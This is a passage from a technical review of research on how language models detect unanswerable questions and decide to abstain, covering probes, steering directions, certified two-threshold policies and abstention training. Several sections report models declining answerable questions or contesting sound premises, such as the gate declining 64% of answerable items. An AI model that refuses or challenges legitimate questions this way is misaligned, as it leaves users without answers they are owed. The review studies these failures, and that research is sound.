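| RepLiQA | 81.4 | 96.4 | 77.8 | 75.3 |
| Natural Questions | 81.7 | 92.3 | 78.6 | 77.1 |
| MuSiQue | 82.5 | 90.8 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

The scores within each column are close, so the dataset the direction came from makes little difference. Gemma's scores vary more, from 71 to 90 on datasets other than the source.

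The thresholds transferred much less well. With the threshold from SQuAD, Llama's SQuAD direction flagged 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but accepted only 16.4% of its answerable ones. After the researchers reset the threshold using MuSiQue questions, it flagged 76.7% and accepted 77.2%. A developer can't make that correction without labelled examples of the new kind of question.

The same directions also worked to some extent on questions without a passage. With the original thresholds, they reached an F1 of 46 to 57 on SelfAware and 36 to 46 on CREPE. Resetting the thresholds raised these scores to 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE. The paper doesn't say whether the scores average over both classes. If they do, random guessing on a balanced set would score about 50, so the higher CREPE scores are only modestly better than chance.

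Lavi and colleagues also tested whether the directions control behaviour. At the strongest setting, adding a direction made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it cut abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. This is good evidence that the direction affects abstention, though the researchers had chosen it because it could make the model write "unanswerable".

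That method of selection doesn't show what the datasets share. A model might detect a missing fact and a philosophical puzzle in entirely different ways, yet become more likely to abstain in both cases. A direction that measured this tendency would transfer between the two kinds of question. It would have to register even a weak tendency, because the direction flagged 80.3% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions, while Llama abstained on only 57.3% of them when the prompt allowed it to. The instruction allowing abstention probably doesn't create the signal, since most of Slobodkin and colleagues' probes did about as well on prompts that never mentioned unanswerability.

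### Inconsistent transfer

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) had less success. They trained linear probes on 2,000 SQuAD questions for Gemma 2, and searched about 131,000 sparse-autoencoder features for individual ones that separated answerable from unanswerable questions. On new SQuAD questions, the probes were about 90% accurate and the best features about 80%.

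The group then tried both on four other datasets. The first had more questions about short passages, and the second had yes-or-no questions. The third had questions that gave values for n and u, but not t, and asked for the result of an expression such as n × t. The fourth had prompts that praised an actor by name and asked whether the model knew the actor's age. The name was either that of a famous actor, such as Gerard Butler, or a random combination of names, such as Tania Scott.

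The results varied widely by dataset and layer. In layer 31, the probe and several features did well on the equations, but both did considerably worse in layer 20. The top features did badly on the yes-or-no questions, and the probe did badly on the actors. Each dataset had some feature that was more than 80% accurate, but training on SQuAD often didn't select it. Combining several features helped on SQuAD but didn't improve on the best single feature for the other datasets.

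How well the probes transferred also depended on chance. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten probes on different samples of SQuAD questions. The probes pointed in similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely.

The choice of threshold may explain some of these failures. Heindrich and colleagues report accuracy at the threshold learned in training. By that measure, Lavi and colleagues' SQuAD direction would also appear to fail on MuSiQue, with 57% accuracy, but resetting the threshold raised its accuracy to 77%. The actor questions probably failed for another reason. They test whether the model recognises a name, and a probe trained to detect missing facts in a passage would not necessarily respond to unfamiliar names.

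### Six datasets and three grounds

Kamiński and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, with two datasets for each of three grounds:

- **Information missing from a math problem:** SUM, which pairs solvable problems with slightly edited versions that have no answer, and UMWP, a set of math word problems.
- **Information missing from a passage:** SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue.
- **Unknowable answers:** SelfAware and KUQ, the collection from Amayuelas and colleagues, limited to questions about the future, unsolved problems, controversies and hypothetical events.

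Kamiński and colleagues took 600 questions from each set (568 from SUM), half of them unanswerable, and recorded the hidden states of six models at the last token of the prompt. They froze each probe and its input scaling before testing it on another dataset. This extends work by Liu and colleagues, who trained probes on 2,000 pairs from SUM but stayed within mathematics. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

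| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset (average for each model) | 0.94–0.98 |
| The two math sets | 0.77–0.97 |
| The two passage sets | 0.77–0.90 |
| Math and SQuAD, layer chosen using four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
| Math and SQuAD, layer chosen using all six | 0.38–0.94 |
| Math and MuSiQue, layer chosen using all six | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transferred well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, in both directions and in every model. Vocabulary can't explain this for SUM or MuSiQue, because the answerable and unanswerable questions in each pair share nearly all their words. A word-based classifier scored 0.48 on MuSiQue and 0.24 on SUM. The SUM score is below chance, probably because the classifier learned one label from a problem and was then tested on its near-twin with the opposite label.

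Shared format is harder to rule out as an explanation. Both math sets consist of word problems, and both passage sets consist of a text and a question, so a probe might transfer within each pair because the prompts have the same form, whatever the reason the questions lack an answer. An experimenter could test this by rewriting a word problem as a passage and a question, with the needed quantity still missing. This would change the format but keep the reason the question has no answer.

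Transfer between math questions and questions about passages was excellent in some models and worse than guessing in others. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. For each model, Kamiński and colleagues used the layer that worked best on average within the individual datasets. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ to that average changed the layer for three of the six models, and the lowest AUROC for transfer between math and SQuAD fell from 0.66 to 0.38.

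SelfAware probes separated SelfAware's own questions almost perfectly but did no better than chance on SUM. This could mean that models represent unknowable answers separately from missing information, but the low scores could also have come from the way SelfAware was built. Before the first transfer run, the researchers decided to call the signals separate if average transfer between datasets was at most 0.65, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. Four of the six models met this rule, two of them only narrowly. All six met it when the researchers chose each probe's layer using only its training dataset. However, the rule applies to all the datasets together, not to SelfAware and SUM specifically.

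### Taking out the words

KUQ has the same flaw as SelfAware, in that its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. A word-based classifier separates them as well as it separates SelfAware's (AUROC 0.94). A classifier trained on either set also reaches an AUROC of about 0.9 on the other, so good transfer between these two sets is little evidence about hidden states.

If SelfAware probes mainly detect question style, that would explain why they fail on SUM, where both classes are math problems in the same style. The model might still have a more general signal for unanswerability that wasn't needed to separate the SelfAware questions.

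To test this, Kamiński and colleagues repeated the transfer tests after lexical residualization, which they had also used on SelfAware. This step subtracts the part of the hidden state that can be predicted from the question's words. It removes the easiest stylistic cues, so the probe has to rely on other differences between the classes. The table shows the resulting AUROC on SUM for probes trained on unknowable questions, and how much the choice of layer mattered for KUQ.

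| Model | SelfAware to SUM | SelfAware to SUM, words removed | KUQ to SUM, layer from six datasets | KUQ to SUM, layer from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

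Removing the words improved transfer from SelfAware in every model and raised it above 0.65 in three. In both Gemma models, the new SelfAware probes did better on math than on KUQ, which has the same ground as SelfAware. If each ground had its own signal, we would expect the opposite. Granite's results do fit separate signals, since transfer to math stayed poor while transfer between SelfAware and KUQ was good (0.78).

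The group also compared the difference-of-means directions across datasets. In every model, the direction for unknowable questions was 5 to 16 degrees further from the math and passage directions than those were from each other.

However, angles depend on the scale of the coordinates. Suppose two datasets have difference vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are 37 degrees apart. If hidden states in general vary three times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, a difference of 3 in the first is equivalent to a difference of 1 in the second. Dividing each coordinate by its spread gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90 degrees apart. Whitening rescales all the coordinates in this way and also removes the correlations between them, so the hidden states vary equally in every direction.

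After whitening, the extra distance disappeared. The unknowable direction ranged from 1.4 degrees further away to 2.4 degrees closer, and it was closer in all three models where the difference was statistically clear. A conclusion that holds in only one set of coordinates is weak, because neither set is the right one.

Kamiński and colleagues therefore call the separation unresolved and claim only that probes transfer within a ground, which seems fair. Resolving this would require pairing unknowable questions with closely matched answerable ones, such as "At what minute did Napoleon decide to marry Joséphine?" with "In what year did Napoleon marry Joséphine?"

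A developer would probably train one detector on several kinds of unanswerable question at once. The researchers tried this with four of the datasets, leaving out one kind at a time. On the omitted kind, the combined probe for Gemma 4 31B reached an AUROC of 0.94 for passages, 0.81 for unknowable questions and 0.78 for math. The figures for Granite were 0.90, 0.77 and 0.67. These results are optimistic because the researchers report the layer that worked best on the omitted kind. Even so, they suggest that a detector trained on a mixture can catch a fair number of questions of a kind it wasn't trained on.

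### Ambiguous questions and invented names

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, controlled the wording more closely by building pairs of questions from the same template and changing only the part that made one of them a question the model should decline. To make a question ambiguous, they removed a detail, turning "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" into a question that could be about more than one film. To test invented names, they took a question about who wrote a real novel and replaced the novel with a made-up one, *Starlight Reverie*.

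The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from 64 pairs of each kind, mainly for Qwen3-4B. The cosine between the ambiguity and invented-name directions was 0.163 where steering worked best. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably real. With so few pairs, sampling noise may make the directions look less alike than they are.

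Steering with the direction for one kind of unanswerable question also affected how often the model declined the other kind. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model decline fewer questions about invented things, and steering with the invented-name direction changed how often it declined ambiguous questions.

The directions may overlap because they reflect a general tendency to decline. Itai and colleagues also computed a direction for harmful requests, and its cosine with the invented-name direction was 0.190, slightly higher than the cosine between invented names and ambiguity. When they subtracted the harmful-request direction, the model made up an actress for a fictional film role that it had previously said it didn't recognise. A harmful request can have an answer, so what these directions share can't be a signal that no answer exists.

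A shared tendency to decline could also explain why training on a single problem affects so many others. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models on one question about the price of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. Each model learned to imitate a frozen copy of itself that had been told to abstain if a question was unanswerable. After ten updates, the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable test questions, up from 47.0%, and the improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When it was trained on the complete problem instead, it abstained on 45.8% of the unanswerable questions.

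The training seems to have changed how the model acted on a signal it already had. Probes fitted to the original model distinguished solvable from unanswerable problems about equally well before and after training, with average AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.955. Li and Gu provide evidence that a model can apply one policy on abstaining across many subjects, but less evidence about whether it recognises different grounds for abstaining in the same way.

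### When information arrives over several turns

A probe can fail when the form of the question changes, even if the reason it can't be answered stays the same. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one turn at a time. In one, a baker wants to know how much money a muffin sale will raise. She has 6 trays, each tray holds 12 muffins, each muffin costs $2, and she is donating a quarter of them. The answer, $108, depends on all four facts, so until she has given them all, the task lacks information just as an incomplete math problem does.

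The group applied probes trained on single questions after each user turn in four models. In the middle and late layers, where these probes normally work best, the AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the models, so the probes tended to rate incomplete conversations as more answerable than complete ones. In 74 to 98% of conversations, they rated the conversation as answerable before the user had given enough information, typically one or two turns too early. In the baker example, a model that answered before the user mentioned the donation would give $144.

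The first one or two layers did better, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85, but Kamiński and colleagues attribute part of that to surface cues. The model's own replies, which become part of the text it processes, may cause part of the failure. Leaving the replies out raised Granite's best AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83.

Probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, but this doesn't show that they track missing information. Later turns are more likely to be complete, and how far the conversation had progressed predicted the label equally well (0.934). A word-based classifier using only the user's messages scored 0.91. When the researchers compared conversations at the same turn, that classifier scored 0.79 and the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81. The researchers still had to train the probes on conversations for the answering gate they built next, because probes trained on single questions would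 have made the model stop asking for details too soon.

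## Using two detectors instead of one

A developer who has collected some unanswerable questions can train an answerability detector on them and use it alongside a confidence score, or add the questions to the correctness predictor's training data with the label "wrong". There is more direct evidence on using separate detectors, though the samples are small.

### Two thresholds and two limits

Wagner combined two scores into a policy and tested it on SelfAware. Write s_A for the answerability score, which comes from a hidden-state probe (P(IK) could also fill this role), and s_C for the score based on output confidence. The system answers a question only if

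s_A ≥ τ_A and s_C ≥ τ_C,

where τ_A and τ_C are the two thresholds. Otherwise it declines.

The policy has to keep two error rates low. R_U is the share of unanswerable items the system answers, and R_W is the share of wrong items it answers. Wagner capped R_U at 15% and R_W at 50%. Among the threshold pairs that met both limits on the tuning questions, he chose the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of correct items the system answers.

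A single threshold loses a lot of coverage because these scores form an L-shaped pattern. Wrong and unanswerable items have similar confidence, so a threshold on confidence alone must be strict to keep both out. Correct and wrong items have similar answerability scores, so a threshold on answerability alone can't remove many wrong items without removing correct ones too.

The 50% limit is lenient. Llama-3.1-8B answered 42% of SelfAware's answerable questions correctly. If a system answered 75% of the questions the model got right and half of those it got wrong, only 52% of its answers to answerable questions would be correct.

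### How certification works

Wagner divided each model's questions into three sets. He used the tuning set to train the scores and choose the thresholds, then froze both. On the certification set, he counted how many unanswerable and wrong items the policy answered. He measured coverage on the test set. The certification questions have to be new because the chosen thresholds may partly fit chance features of the tuning questions.

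A low count in a small sample doesn't prove that the true rate is low. The Llama certification set had 41 unanswerable questions, and the two-threshold policy answered none of them. If the policy's true rate of answering such questions were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^41. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^41 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07.

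The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound of 7% is below the 15% limit, so the policy passes. When the policy answers some questions, the calculation uses the probability of that many answers or fewer. The same policy answered 3 of 18 wrong items, or 17%, which gives a bound of 38%. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. A policy is certified if both bounds are within their limits.

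With samples this small, a single question can decide whether a policy is certified. Qwen2.5-3B's certification set had only 28 unanswerable questions. Every policy answered one of them, which gave a bound of 16%, just over the limit. Answering none would have given a bound of 10%. With 18 wrong items, even a policy that answered none would have a bound of 15%. When Wagner tried stricter limits of 20% and 30% on wrong answers, the two-threshold policy failed certification on every model.

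### How much coverage two thresholds keep

Wagner compared the policy with a threshold on either score alone and with a learned blend, which combines both scores by logistic regression. The table gives coverage on the test set, and a tick marks policies certified for both limits.

| Model | Correct items in the test set | Confidence only | Answerability only | Two thresholds | Learned blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
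| Gemma 2 2B | 8 | 0.12 ✓ | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.88 ✓ |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 0.27 ✓ | 0.55 ✓ | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 0.31 ✓ | 0.44 ✓ | 0.75 ✓ | 0.81 ✓ |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17 | 0.41 | 0.35 ✓ | 0.47 ✓ | 0.47 |

Llama offers the cleanest comparison because it is the only model for which all four policies passed. Two thresholds covered 12 of 16 questions, more than double the 5 covered by confidence alone. But with only 16 questions, the 95% intervals for true coverage would be wide, at about 48 to 93% with two thresholds and 11 to 59% with confidence alone.

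The two-threshold policy passed certification on two of the five models, while confidence alone and answerability alone each passed on three. On Qwen2.5-7B it answered all 11 correct items, but it failed because it had also answered 9 of 22 wrong items in the certification set. On Gemma it answered 7 of 22 wrong items, one too many to pass. Wagner writes that the two-threshold policy was the only one certified for the 14-billion-parameter model, but his table shows that answerability alone also passed, though it answered 6 of 17 correct items while the two-threshold policy answered 8.

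To see how much the results depended on how he split the questions, Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits for four of the models. On Llama, the two-threshold policy passed in 68 splits, and its coverage averaged 0.59, well below the 0.75 in the table. On the other three models, it passed in 18 to 32 splits. When it passed, its error rate on the test set never exceeded the limit for unanswerable questions and rarely exceeded the limit for wrong answers, which is reassuring about the certificates. But Wagner doesn't report the other policies' averages over these splits, so we can't tell how much more coverage the two-threshold policy usually provides.

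A certificate also applies only to questions like those in the certification set. Wagner's answerability threshold for *CREPE*, which rejected most sound questions, passed in only about half of the random splits.

### Why a learned blend can keep more

A policy that requires a question to clear two thresholds can reject good candidates. Suppose both thresholds are 0, and a question scores 2 for answerability and −0.1 for confidence. The policy declines it because its confidence score is slightly too low. A policy that adds the scores and requires a total of at least 0.5 would accept this question, but would decline one that scored 0.1 on each measure, which the two-threshold policy accepts. If a very high score on one measure can make up for a slightly low score on the other, adding the scores may keep more correct items at the same error rates.

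On Llama, however, the blend's advantage in coverage was a single question, 13 of 16 against 12.

Given labelled questions, a developer can measure the two error rates separately for any rule that answers or declines. Wagner argues that a blend can't provide a separate certificate for each risk, but his results don't quite support this, because he calculated separate bounds for the blend too. On Llama they were identical to those of the two-threshold policy, since both answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions and 3 of the 18 wrong items.

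A blended score doesn't let a developer control the two risks separately. It has only one threshold, so a developer who raises it to stop more unanswerable questions will also lose answers to answerable ones. A blended score also doesn't show why the system declined. With two scores, a system could search for documents when confidence is low, and ask for clarification or check the premise when answerability is low.

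### Choosing which premises to challenge

Wagner tested this kind of routing on 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from *CREPE*, none of which he had used to train the probe. He wrote an instruction telling the model to briefly point out what was wrong, instead of answering, if a question contained a false assumption. He gave this instruction with every question, with a random 35%, or with the 35% the probe rated most suspicious. The table shows the share of questions whose premise the model contested.

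| Questions with the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B, false premises | Llama-3.1-8B, sound | Qwen2.5-7B, false premises | Qwen2.5-7B, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The instruction alone made both models contest premises almost indiscriminately. In one reply, a model claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, "is not an antibiotic". Using the probe to choose which questions got the instruction was clearly better than choosing the same number at random. The models contested more false premises and fewer sound questions.

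Wagner's rates imply that the probe improves the precision of the challenges by less than the rough tripling he reports. In this balanced sample, the share of Llama's challenges that concerned a false premise rose from 56% to 75%. On a forum where a quarter of the questions have a false premise, the same rates would raise that share from 30% to 50%.

A challenge is useful only if the correction is right. Wagner compared the replies with the corrections in *CREPE*, using a program that judges whether one text supports another. When every question came with the instruction, Llama gave a correct correction for 47% of the false-premise questions and Qwen for 61%. Of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises, 53% gave the right correction. The program can miss a correction that uses different words, so the true shares may be higher.

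If the probe routed 100 questions from the forum, Llama would contest about 10 of the 25 false premises. If 53% of these challenges were right here too, it would correct 5 or 6 of the premises properly. It would also contest about 10 of the 75 sound questions. Routing makes premise checks much less harmful, but with Llama they would still produce more wrongful challenges than proper corrections.

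Newer models have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues compared several prompting, fact-checking and fine-tuning methods on models that included Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Methods that caught more false premises usually also challenged more sound questions. The researchers gave the models individual premises, asked whether each was true, and traced the problem to weak fact-checking. On premises about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 to 98% of the false ones but accepted only 13 to 33% of the true ones.

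When Wang and colleagues then weighted their results by their estimate that 13% of real questions have a false premise, simply answering the question did best. They didn't test using a hidden-state probe to route questions, which might have reduced the number of sound questions challenged. But at Llama's rates in Wagner's trial, if only 13% of questions had a false premise, fewer than a third of the questions challenged would have one.

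### Gates and simple prompts

The case for a separate detector also depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Kamiński and colleagues used their probes as a gate that stops the model from answering questions that seem unanswerable, and compared the gate with simple prompts. The gate doesn't check for wrong answers, so the comparison tests only the answerability half of Wagner's policy.

For single questions, each gate trained on every kind of unanswerable question except the one under test. The system converted the probe's score into a probability that the question was unanswerable and declined to answer if that probability was at least 0.5. The competing prompt was a one-line instruction to abstain when a question couldn't be answered. A response counted as right if the system declined an unanswerable question or answered an answerable one correctly.

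In conversations where a user reveals the details of a task one turn at a time, the gate made the model ask for a missing detail instead of answering. A simulated user then replied with a fact not yet revealed. The researchers trained these gates on other conversations. The simplest competing method, a recap, restated everything the user had said and then had the model give its final answer. The table shows the share of right responses to single questions and the share of conversations that ended with a right answer.

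| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions: ordinary answering | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Single questions: one-line prompt | 0.636 | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.582 |
| Single questions: gate | 0.589 | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.515 |
| Conversations: ordinary answering | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Conversations: recap | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
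| Conversations: gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Conversations: gate given the true labels | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |

On single questions, the gate beat ordinary answering by 15 to 21 percentage points but trailed the one-line prompt by 5 to 9. The threshold seems to be the main reason. In Qwen and Granite, the two models the researchers examined more closely, the gate declined 94 to 99% of the math questions and none of the SQuAD ones. Within most datasets it ranked questions better than chance, but a probability of 0.5 meant different things for different kinds of questions. Overall, the Qwen gate declined 86% of unanswerable questions and 64% of answerable ones. None of the thresholds the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 0.9, brought the gate up to the level of the prompt in either model.

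In conversations, the gate did significantly better than ordinary answering for Granite and Gemma and significantly worse for Qwen. It made no clear difference for Ministral. The gate did significantly worse than the recap for Qwen and Granite.

Better detection would not have helped much here. The gate asked its questions at sensible moments, since information was still missing for 74 to 88% of them, compared with 54 to 58% when the model asked at random moments. Even a gate given the true labels would have raised the success rate by at most 0.08. When the gate failed to stop a premature answer, the model usually corrected itself later, as Qwen did in the muffin conversation once the baker mentioned the donation.

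Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the main limit is how well the models use the replies to their questions. In all four models, a gate that kept asking until the user had revealed every fact did better than the gate with the true labels, but it needed to know in advance how many facts there were. This suggests that models benefit from continuing to ask questions even after they have enough information to answer.

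### Adding unanswerable questions to the training data

A correctness predictor that is itself trained on unanswerable questions should catch the kinds that are well represented in its training data, but it is more likely to miss kinds that the developer leaves out.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the training set now includes unanswerable questions centred at (1, −3), so the predictor learns to use y as well as x. Suppose also that there is a third coordinate, z, which is unrelated to the training labels. If another kind of unanswerable question is centred at (1, 0, −3), a predictor that ignores z will give those questions the same scores as correctly answered ones. The AUROC between the two groups will be 0.5, however many questions of the first kind the training set contains.

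The share of unanswerable questions in the training data also affects the scores. Suppose half of the training questions are unanswerable, and a new question resembles the answerable and unanswerable ones equally. The predictor will give it a 50% chance of having an answer. If only 13% of the questions people ask are unanswerable, the correct figure is 87%. Unless the developer adjusts for this, the system will decline to answer too often.

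Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question, then tested how well that judgment carried over to new datasets. Each training run used 2,000 examples from a single dataset, half of them unanswerable. The table gives average accuracy over four datasets, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
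|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| Fixed difference-of-means direction | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Training with LoRA | 0.912 | 0.689 |

Training the judgment into the model with LoRA gave the best results on familiar data, but on new data it was slightly worse than asking the model. The fixed direction did almost as well on new data as on familiar data. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the researchers reset its threshold to the median score on each new dataset and made no such adjustment for the LoRA-trained models. Using the median works only because exactly half of the questions were unanswerable.

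In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used a small network that altered the same model's hidden states to teach it to choose "cannot answer" as a third option in two-choice problems. After training on problems based on MuSiQue, the model scored 0.682 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the more sensible continuation of a text. Without this training, but with "cannot answer" offered in the prompt, it scored 0.702. Resetting the threshold raised these scores to 0.744 and 0.784, so a bad threshold caused much of the trained model's error, but the model still scored lower with the training than without it.

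Training on a mixture of two datasets, with the same total number of examples, made the unadjusted threshold work better. The model wrongly declined 10% of HellaSwag's answerable problems instead of 27%, and its accuracy reached 0.744. More varied training data therefore seems useful, although it didn't raise accuracy above what resetting the threshold had achieved.

In all of these tests, questions were unanswerable because the supplied text lacked the necessary information. The same is true of *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026), which trained a model on questions with sufficient and insufficient evidence. The model gave unsupported answers to only 9.5% of unanswerable questions from outside datasets. Neither study shows that such training would help with false premises or ambiguous questions.

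Other recent work trains models to abstain on a broader mixture of questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on a set of questions, about 60% of them unanswerable. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the models kept their ability to answer other questions. But the test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so the study didn't test abstention on a kind of question left out of training.

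Mixed training can also make a model too cautious. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) trained a comparison model on 23,056 unanswerable math problems and 56,780 answerable ones. That model abstained 46.2% of the time, compared with 26.1% for a model trained with the paper's own method, and was less accurate on answerable questions.

No published study appears to have trained a correctness predictor on several kinds of unanswerable question and tested it on a kind left out of training. The closest evidence comes from Kamiński and colleagues, who trained single-question gates on a mixture of kinds. The gates' rankings transferred to the omitted kind much better than their thresholds did.

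Some evidence also suggests that a model can learn to decline unanswerable questions without training on any. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* trained small Qwen models on math problems that all had answers. The reward was highest for a right answer, lower for "I don't know", and zero for a wrong answer. The models learned to decline problems they were likely to get wrong. The researchers then tested this behaviour on the 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, which include false premises, ambiguous questions and unknowable facts.

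With a prompt to be careful and avoid guessing, the trained model had an average F1 of 0.677 for abstaining, compared with 0.590 for a standard 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. We would expect this improvement under the shared-signal hypothesis. However, about 45% of the test questions were unanswerable, so a system that declined every question would score about 0.62 on the pooled set. With a prompt that encouraged more attempts to answer, the trained model's F1 was only 0.472, so some of the improvement may come from declining more questions, whether or not they had answers.
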